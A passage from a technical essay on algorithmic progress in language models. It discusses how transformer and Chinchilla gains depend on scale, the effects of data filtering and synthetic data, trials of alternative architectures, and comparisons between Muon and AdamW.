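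| Compute used by the modern transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 37-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300-fold |
| 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 7,900-fold |

Only the top row lies within the range that the team tested for both designs. The rest extends the fitted lines.

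The table also shows why the transformer's value was hard to estimate from the historical record. The 2024 paper gave the transformer a single compute-equivalent gain of about 7, but one number can't describe a gain that grows from single digits to the thousands.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Making this choice better also brought gains that grew with scale, without changing the network's architecture. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only about 1.9 times larger for each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow roughly threefold, and demonstrated this with Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in the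 2020 rule to the small size of Kaplan's models, to parameters left out of the count, and to a warm-up phase that stayed the same length however long the training run was.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the mistake wasted. They assumed that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct, calculated the loss from splitting each budget by Kaplan's rule, and then calculated how much compute the better split would need to reach the same loss. By their formula, the correction saves almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 7-fold at 10²³. Kaplan's rule was nearly right around the scales at which people first used it, but it wasted a lot of compute when they extended it to much larger runs.

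The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be inaccurate. With their corrected values, the saving at 10²³ FLOP is about 4-fold. The pattern still holds, but the correction seems less important than the paper suggests.

No one corrected the rule for two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

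### What the totals count

The paper's totals are the product of the individual gains at the compute levels available to leading developers. In the first version, the total extended to 2025 was a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch from the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule accounted for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, and everything else together for about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes made up 91% of the progress, and they still make up most of it in the revised paper.

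The historical estimate of a 22,000-fold gain is about 6.5 times the experiments' revised 3,360-fold gain for 2023. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the difference. Byrnes had been puzzled that the first version matched the historical estimate so well, because it left out things that ought to count, including the inventions that made long contexts practical. With the lower total, those omissions could account for part of the difference.

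The totals also depend on the design chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of model every year, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts, and changes only the amount of compute. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises every year even though the company has invented nothing, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Compute budgets grow about fourfold a year, so a gain that grows as c^0.39, where c is compute, rises by about 70% a year; Gundlach and colleagues give about 63%. Measured against a "dense" transformer, in which every token passes through the whole network, the same models have a constant 2-fold advantage.

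A rise in algorithmic efficiency therefore doesn't measure how many new methods were invented. Newer methods did bring a very large gain in efficiency over the designs of 2012, but most of that gain appeared only because developers kept buying compute.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 13 months. With growing compute, it rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. These figures use the totals from the first version. The revised constants would make the contrast somewhat smaller, because they give the transformer an advantage over the LSTM of about 90-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 7,900-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

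Even the 13-month figure overstates progress in the later years, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Without that switch, a researcher limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained perhaps 2- or 3-fold from eight years of new methods, by the paper's estimates.

### How far the fits can be trusted

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and the LSTM runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from there to 10²³. The LSTM trend has to be extrapolated even further, because matching a transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP would take an LSTM more than 10²⁴, seven orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM run in the study. If the LSTM's scaling trend changes anywhere in that range, the total could be much too high or much too low.

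The revised paper tests how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way. When the team held the curve fixed at the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed its slope, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the other constant, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, although this also moves the curve away from the losses they observed. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the claim that a few inventions dominate is much more robust than any particular total.

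Tuning is a more serious worry, because statistical checks on the fit can't detect it. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale an LSTM. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they took most of the other LSTM settings from the 2017 recipe, developed for much smaller datasets. One of those settings, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, turned out to be harmful. Switching it off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. By the paper's scaling law for LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. If another mistake of this size remains, and especially if it gets worse as the model grows, part of the measured difference in exponents is due to the training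 recipe rather than the architecture.

The study also used a plain LSTM rather than newer variants. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernised LSTM, called xLSTM, reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute. The weak scaling is therefore specific to the LSTM of 2017 and does not apply to recurrent networks in general. This is some evidence for the existence claim, since a design that the field had largely abandoned had a good deal of unused potential. But nobody found that potential until well after the transformer had succeeded.

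The short training passages probably bias the result the other way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A passage of only 128 tokens has few later tokens on which a transformer can do better. Counting FLOP also ignores that a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which an LSTM can't, so the transformer's advantage in time and money was probably larger than its advantage in FLOP.

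The period studied ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought considers it likely but unproven that the reinforcement learning used to train them also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before rewards can reinforce the success, and small models seldom do. Nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute, and measuring it well would be hard because several earlier training stages also affect the result.

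Mixture-of-experts may be underrated as well. In the discussion of *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post presenting the results, one commenter argued that these models need much more training text per active parameter than dense ones do, so a study that gives both the same amount will understate the benefit of mixture-of-experts. The commenter read a 2025 paper as showing a 3-fold gain when one-eighth of the experts are active and a 6-fold gain at one in thirty-two. Forethought cites two other papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. These estimates disagree widely, but they cast doubt on the fixed 2-fold gain that the team took from the literature instead of running its own mixture-of-experts experiments. If they are right, mixture-of-experts is a third scale-dependent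 improvement, besides the transformer and Chinchilla, and the team's totals understate its contribution.

Scale dependence doesn't easily explain Ho's observation that models improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the likelier cause.

### Whether another such change is likely

Two readers of the forum post drew opposite conclusions from the same result. One noted that apart from two changes, no software improvement had been very large, and expected progress to gradually end if hardware stopped growing. The other replied that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, nobody can say what a third would do.

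The evidence favours pessimism about outpacing scaling by accumulating small improvements. Years of work on normalisation, activation functions and position encodings barely changed the transformer's scaling exponent, and the gains overlapped.

The record is more encouraging for architectures. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the revised fits put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 90-fold. Compute budgets growing about 4.1-fold a year take a little over three years to grow that much. One invention therefore outpaced scaling for a while, and further scaling increased its advantage. The fits already show a 6-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny budget by modern standards, so a researcher with little compute can sometimes detect a method whose benefit depends on scale, though they would have missed the Chinchilla correction. But one architectural change of this size in more than a decade is too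 little history to forecast when the next will come.

Forethought also argues that larger compute budgets make better methods easier to recognise. If transformers were still unknown, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice. Larger budgets may also make it possible to use methods that do nothing at smaller scales. On this view, trying to hold back new methods while compute keeps growing would not work well, whereas capping the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress too. The argument also weakens the case that clever methods could replace scale, because scale helps people find them. It does not establish how much remains to be found with existing compute.

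Researchers disagree about whether the exponent can still be improved. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models. For example, they attribute the rate at which loss falls with training time to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Changes to data or architecture would then shift the curve without making it steeper. The nearly equal exponents of the retro and modern transformers fit this account. Liu and Gore don't regard the limit as permanent, and think studying these mechanisms may lead to designs with better exponents.

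Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that they have already found methods that change scaling exponents. They start with looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times, and grow them by adding loops during training. Growing the model changed the exponents most, whether or not it reused the same layers. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, the set of reasoning and knowledge tasks used for nanochat, with about a twentieth of the compute, and the savings increase with scale. If others confirm the change in exponent at larger sizes, it would be the kind of improvement the optimistic reading predicts. However, the 20-fold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and some of the saving may come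 from better training text.

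## Experiments that separate data from model design

Gundlach and colleagues trained every architecture on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure how much a developer gains from better text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain comes from better data. He thinks few recent changes to the algorithms themselves had much effect. He considers reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the main exception, but thinks even that depended heavily on data.

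His clearest example compares Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The architecture and training set-up are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would have needed many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up using its own kind of data. "Better data" covers several practices:

- Filtering means discarding most of a web crawl and keeping the pages most likely to help.
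- Expert-written data comes from doctors, scientists and other specialists whom companies pay to write questions, answers and worked reasoning. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that organise such work, at around $1 billion each.
- Synthetic data is any training text that a model writes, such as exercises or a rewritten web page. When a stronger model writes it, training on it is also a form of distillation.

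Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations. A child coached for an exam from birth will outscore an equally able child who has never seen an exam. Developers now fill training sets with mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks, so some of the progress may be specific to them. He also suspects that systems needing so much hand-made material lack some core ability to learn, which made him expect AGI somewhat later. Critics reply that models also improve at tasks nobody trained them on.

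He admits that he offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's training set was also larger than Llama 2's, so his example mixes data quality with quantity. To separate the effects of data and recipe, he proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with compute fixed, to see which change helps more. He would bet heavily that the change in data does.

### Comparing datasets with the recipe fixed

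*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of data separately from model design. It drew on 240 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments across five scales. It fixed the architecture and training settings at each scale, so that only the choice of text varied.

Filtering with a trained model was the most important step. The best filter was a simple classifier that learned from examples of good and bad text and scored each page by its words and pairs of words. It beat more elaborate approaches, such as asking a language model whether a page would be useful. Changing only the filter's details raised the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 35% to 44%. Human judgements of quality helped little in choosing good training text.

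The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the raw text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. The two models also differ in their training recipes and amount of training text, so the compute gap can't be attributed to data quality alone. The controlled runs are better evidence that the choice of text matters a great deal when the architecture stays the same.

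Further gains from filtering seem possible. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on data from its pipeline needs 34.4% less compute to match the score of one trained on DCLM data, about a 1.5-fold gain. The pipeline also keeps 25% more text from the same crawl. The developers made these comparisons themselves.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 came close to Millidge's full test, at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and each includes its year's choices of architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, like those used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection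 filtered with a classifier.

The experimenters trained all 49 combinations at one budget, and some of them at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best split between model size and data. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They avoided scoring by loss because any fixed test text would favour the training collection that resembled it most. To measure a compute-equivalent gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection reached the older one's score.

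| What changes between 2019 and 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The 15-fold figure comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. The experimenters' one-standard-deviation interval for that rate, 1.49 to 1.65, gives a range of 11- to 20-fold.

This is far below the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, since giving each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points for every combination of recipe and collection. One likely reason for the shortfall is the small scale of the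 runs. The old recipe with new data reaches the 2019 score using only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the new recipe has to save compute on an even smaller run, where its advantage may be small.

The shortfall also makes it harder to determine how much of the gain comes from data and how much from the recipe. Changing the data first yields a 12-fold gain, and changing the recipe afterward yields a further gain of about 1.25-fold. If the recipe changes first, it yields 3.7-fold and the data then yields about 4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for between 52% and 92% of the joint gain, so Millidge would win his bet in either order, but perhaps only narrowly.

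The separate gains are close to Byrnes's guesses for nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which were 8-fold from data and 5-fold from learning algorithms. However, the joint result suggests that he may have overestimated the combined gain by multiplying them.

Even the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below most historical estimates and far below the growth in compute budgets. The experiment leaves out progress from better tokenizers, longer contexts, expert-written data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The experimenters also tuned little besides the peak learning rate, and say the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars indicate.

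The size of the data gain also depends on the benchmark. The Pile is newer and larger than OpenWebText but did worse, probably because its patents, court opinions, medical papers and code do little to help with easy questions in ordinary English. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), models trained on web text selected by the DCLM filter predicted code worse than models trained on a more varied selection, apparently because the filter favours prose. Adding back varied code gave the best results overall. A test suite with more programming could rank the collections differently.

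The 3.7-fold gain from recipes may leave out their main benefit, which is to make very large training runs possible. The same may be true of the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. In very large runs, parameter updates can become unstable, memory can run out, or communication between chips can take too long. The experimenters point out that many of the best-known changes since GPT-2 removed such obstacles. These changes include mixture-of-experts, better placement of normalisation layers, and FlashAttention, a way to compute attention with less movement of data within the chip. Few of these obstacles appear at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 50 million times smaller than recent estimates for the largest pretraining runs.

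### Filtering at larger scale

Small models may benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste on low-quality text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested what happens when capacity and training time are plentiful. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the same 240-trillion-token pool, repeating the text many times where necessary.

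For the smallest sample, the team compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, models that trained long enough did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. Large models even learned something from extra documents whose words the team had randomly shuffled. The team suggests that a large enough network can process bad text in components that do not interfere with what it learns from good text, whereas a small network has to use the same components for both.

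This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that datasets rank in nearly the same order across a wide range of scales. The results differ because Li and colleagues enlarged the pool of text along with the model. Each of their runs used fewer than 2% as many tokens as its pool contained, so a strict filter still left enough text. Mohri and colleagues held the pool fixed while they increased compute, so a model trained on strictly filtered text had to repeat the same pages when the raw pool still had new ones.

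Frontier developers are moving slowly towards the second situation. By extrapolation, training on the full pool would beat using RefinedWeb's moderately strict filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. The extrapolation goes from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, so the date of the crossover could be badly wrong. If the trend is right, though, the gain from filtering shrinks as compute grows, unlike the transformer's gain, which increases, and Sutton's pattern would apply to data as well.

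### The limit on available text

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet, but much less survives strict filtering. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Earlier research found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline would provide roughly 15 trillion tokens. Developers also often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

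A better training method could stretch this supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests how low the loss can go with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training text, matched the loss that the standard recipe would reach with 2.29 times as many tokens. The best recipe matched what the standard one would reach with 5.17 times as many. Fits at larger token counts suggest that the advantage stays about constant as the dataset grows, although the paper describes those fits as noisy. This is some evidence for the existence claim, because researchers had spent years optimising for compute while text was plentiful and had left a severalfold saving in data unused. However, that saving requires more compute, so the method complements scale rather than replacing it.

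### Text written by language models

Developers can also make more text, for example by rewriting web pages. Rewriting adds few new facts, but may present the existing ones in a form that a model learns from more easily. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no speed-up.

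Textbook chapters written by a model did notably worse when used as the only training data. This result resembled "model collapse", the decline in quality that theorists have predicted when models train on the output of other models. Training on the rephrased text produced no such decline, but Kang and colleagues tested only one round of generation. Their results also suggest that synthetic text becomes less useful as the trained model gets larger.

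Their baseline was unfiltered web text, so filtering alone may have given part of the speed-up. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline, the filtered DCLM text, which averaged 13.77 across 12 benchmarks. (UltraFineWeb scored 13.00, so the crossed experiment may not have used the best data available in 2025.) Most existing rephrasing methods did no better than the DCLM text. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems with worked solutions raised the average to 15.31. Rewriting them as tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials helped somewhat less. The benchmarks include tests of mathematics and table reading, so some of the gain may come from practice with the formats being tested.

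The size of the generator, the model that rewrites the text, hardly mattered above a billion parameters. With the same mathematical prompt, text from a generator 27 times larger led to a slightly lower score of 14.76. Kang and colleagues likewise found a 70-billion-parameter generator no better than one with 8 billion. If the gain came mainly from passing on a stronger model's knowledge, the larger generators should have done better, so the format of the text probably matters more.

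*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) treats rephrasing as data augmentation, which makes varied copies of existing examples, rather than as a way for a model to improve itself by rewriting its own training text. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced no useful rephrasings. The main experiments had to use an outside generator instead of the paper's own models, which had been trained on only 200 million tokens. Such generators have been trained on far more text than the small models that learn from their output, and some of what they learned presumably carries over into the rephrasings.

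*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters performed better when trained on its synthetic text, which stays close to a limited set of human documents, than when trained on the same amount of new human text. If that holds for models hundreds of times larger, the supply of human text will matter much less.

### Whether better data is a technique or an input

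A filter is a technique because anyone can copy it and it gets more out of existing text. The pages in the DCLM pool all date from before 2023 and were already in a public archive when somebody found a good way to choose among them. That was an overhang in the sense used here, and a simple classifier made use of part of it. But the pool is finite, and the gains from better selection are limited.

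Expert-written data is closer to an input, because a company has to pay for each new batch, much as it pays for chips. A company that knows how to commission good questions still has to pay for the answers.

Distillation is harder to classify. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so leaving out the larger model's compute makes the result look like a new efficiency gain. Some researchers have tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data from historical estimates and still found very fast progress, so this omission cannot fully explain it. Byrnes also mentions a form of distillation that needs no larger model. Developers have a model reason about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer with less reasoning. This turns compute used to run the model into training data, so the gain depends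 on both a technique and more compute.

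## Trials of alternatives to the transformer

The basic design of language models has changed less since 2017 than the text they learn from, even though researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer and several replacements for it. The papers usually include an experiment in which the new method wins. Other researchers less often rebuild the method and compare it with the transformer on equal terms, and most methods have done much worse in those trials.

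### Changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 transformer variants in a single Google codebase. Their standard transformer had 223 million parameters. They gave nearly every variant about the same number of parameters or operations and the same training settings, then tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

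Most of the changes the team tested did not help. Some of the successful ones were small, such as a better activation function or a simpler normalisation. Others added parameters or slowed training. Several, including mixture-of-experts, were developed in the same codebase the team used for testing, which suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the software.

The unsuccessful changes may have needed different settings. The team checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in training it had a loss of 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard transformer. Only 2 of 25 retuning attempts improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. That improvement came partly from cutting the number of repeats from 16 to 2, which removes most of what made the design different.

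A change that does nothing for a model with 223 million parameters might still help a larger one. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* by training more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Several designs matched or beat the standard transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. The standard transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved most steeply with compute. The Performer, which approximates attention using compute that grows in proportion to the length of the text, scaled badly. Increasing its size from about 220 million to 740 million parameters cut its pretraining error by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. These estimates of scaling are rough because every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, and the team acknowledges that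 it scaled its largest mixture-of-experts model poorly.

Newer ideas have not done much better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two changes clearly helped and five clearly hurt. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two helpful changes broke down on all three attempts.

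The paper's title is a little too negative, though. Seven changes that had positive results at the smaller size all beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters too, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points averaged over 12 benchmarks. The team trained only one baseline at that size, so an unlucky baseline run would have made all seven look better than they are. Even so, the changes look like the small tweaks Amodei describes, which are worth having but hard to tell from noise.

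### State-space and linear-attention layers

Attention compares each new token with a stored record of every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory grows in proportion to the length. State-space layers such as Mamba, and linear-attention layers such as Gated DeltaNet, store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does. Unlike an LSTM, they update that state with a linear operation, so chips can process a whole training text in parallel.

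The state in Gated DeltaNet is a matrix, S, that works like a lookup table. Each token supplies a key k (a vector of length 1), a value v to store under that key, and two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. In the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use, the update is

S_new = α·S_old·(I − 2β·kkᵀ) + v·kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Looking something up means multiplying the matrix by its key, which gives

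S_new·k = α(1 − 2β)·S_old·k + v

If β is one half, the first term vanishes and the table returns exactly v, so the new value replaces whatever the table held under that key. If β is near zero, the old content stays, and α sets how fast it fades. The rule is close to one step of gradient descent towards returning v for k, so the layer learns a little as it processes its input. Layers built for "test-time training" or "learned memory" extend this by replacing the table with a small neural network.

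A table of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of separate facts. Merrill and colleagues tested small networks on recalling one entry from a list of 128 ones and zeros. A pure Gated DeltaNet network scored 68%, where guessing would give 50%, while a transformer was nearly perfect. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the layer, already combined it with attention over a window of recent tokens because of this limit.

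Pure versions, which have no attention, have also stayed fairly small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts the published Mamba, RWKV and Hyena models below 15 billion parameters. Hybrids have been scaled further. According to the same paper, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 all keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. The remaining layers are not always recurrent. In gpt-oss, they use attention restricted to a window of recent tokens, so its design departs much less from the transformer than that of Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet.

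Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, ran an unusually well-controlled comparison of a transformer and a hybrid at a useful scale. The institute had already trained Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens. To make Olmo Hybrid, the team replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and changed little else. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Each token took about the same compute to process, so the compute-equivalent gains are roughly 1.5 on web text and 2 on MMLU.

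Later stages of training gave less clear results. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at a length of 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the team had also changed how the hybrid handles position. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for less than half of the improvement. After the team applied much of Olmo 3's recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, the hybrid kept its lead on MMLU but scored 10% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Olmo 3 scored 20%. The recipe may suit Olmo 3 better because the institute developed it for that model.

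To see whether the advantage grows with scale, the team trained models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to each design. They could not distinguish the exponents. When they set both exponents to 0.22 for every design, the constant B, which sets the penalty for limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The hybrid therefore incurs the same data penalty with fewer tokens, by a factor of

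(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

That factor holds at every scale. The paper also projects savings in training text that grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but this projection comes from a looser fit, and the team considers that fit's individual constants too uncertain to compare. At 10²² FLOP, the same fit predicts that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

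The kind of recurrent layer mattered a great deal. Hybrids built with Mamba-2 beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes but lost to it at the largest, 1 billion parameters. A team that had tried only Mamba-2 might well have concluded that hybrids don't scale.

### Text diffusion

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens has been blanked out. To write, it starts with only blanks and fills in several at each step, which can be much faster.

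Diffusion language models are much less efficient to train than left-to-right models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier measurements. In 2025, Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much compute as a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. Later work put the figure at 23 for a version that replaces tokens with random ones, and at 20 for a version that adds continuous noise. The *Revisiting* paper reports a substantial reduction in the 16-fold gap. The comparisons may be somewhat unfair to diffusion, because researchers can usually calculate only a lower bound on the probability a diffusion model assigns to a text.

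Diffusion does better when text is scarce. Two of the studies in that review found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes left-to-right models if both train on the same text many times. This is probably because each pass masks different tokens, which gives the model new predictions to learn from the same text. Diffusion uses extra compute to get more out of limited data, like the heavily regularised models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. That isn't worthwhile while text is plentiful, but it could become so if developers run short of text before they run short of chips.

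### New optimizers

An optimizer sets how a network's parameters change after each batch of examples. AdamW, the usual choice, updates each parameter separately, whereas Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters at once. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the gradient's strength along each. It then replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction gets a step of equal size and a few strong ones can't dominate. It does this with a short series of matrix multiplications, without computing U and V. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that AdamW still updates some parts of a network trained with Muon, such as the token embeddings.

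The guide repeats a widely quoted claim that the Muon optimizer needs about half as much compute as AdamW. *Muon* (2025), a paper on combining Muon with mixture-of-experts, reports that it needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, with a slightly larger saving in larger models.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that such claims were due in large part to badly tuned baselines. They found that changing only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and with one to eight times the data recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach the same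 loss. Muon and similar optimizers were 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Muon's benefit apparently shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's grows.

The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), is more encouraging. Ordinary Muon again gave a gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which fixes the size of the parameter matrices instead of letting weight decay shrink them, gave 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter run, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

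Muon's steps also take longer to compute. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on the small language models when the two had equal training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time on those models. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the extra time cancelled some or all of Muon's advantage per step in diffusion models with up to 15 billion parameters. More efficient code can reduce the extra time, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got it below 10%.

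Very large runs may also favour Muon because it works well with larger batches. A developer with thousands of chips wants to process many examples between updates, but AdamW stops benefiting beyond a certain batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter hybrid, with 8 billion parameters active per token, on a trillion tokens. Muon produced a better model than AdamW, even with twice the batch size. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon or a variant of it.

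However, a lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) find that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon, and that larger models need less data per parameter for this to happen.

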